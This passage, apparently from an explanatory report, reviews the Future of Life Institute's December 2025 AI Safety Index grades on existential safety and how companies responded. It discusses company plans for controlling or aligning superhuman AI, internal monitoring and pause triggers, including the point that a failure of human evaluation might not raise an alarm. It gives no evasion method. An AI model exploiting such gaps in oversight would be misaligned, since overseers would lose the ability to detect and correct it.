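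Each company names at least one candidate method, so it is too strong to say they have no plan. Their plans are much weaker on when they would need the method and what would make them abandon it. OpenAI has the clearest trigger for a pause, but that trigger depends on an alarm, and a failure of human evaluation might not raise one.

### The Future of Life Institute's ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. The existential safety category covers a company's safety research, its internal monitoring, and whether it has published a strategy for controlling or aligning superhuman systems. In the December 2025 edition, no company got higher than a D in this category, although Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall.

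Google DeepMind responded that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models' capabilities grew. That July, it had objected that the ratings in an earlier edition did not reflect all its safety work. OpenAI said that safety was central to how it built and deployed AI. xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply accusing the media of lying.

The grades should be read with some care, because the institute wants tighter limits on AI development and its graders can give little credit for work that companies keep private. Each grade also combines several questions, so it can't show whether a company lacks a method, hasn't tested it or has no plan for what to do if the method fails. The December 2025 grades came before Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, which disclosed much more about both companies' practices. Google DeepMind had some reason to object,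 since its April paper was a published strategy of the kind the graders were looking for. But the company promised to improve safety as capabilities grow, without saying when it would give up on its method.
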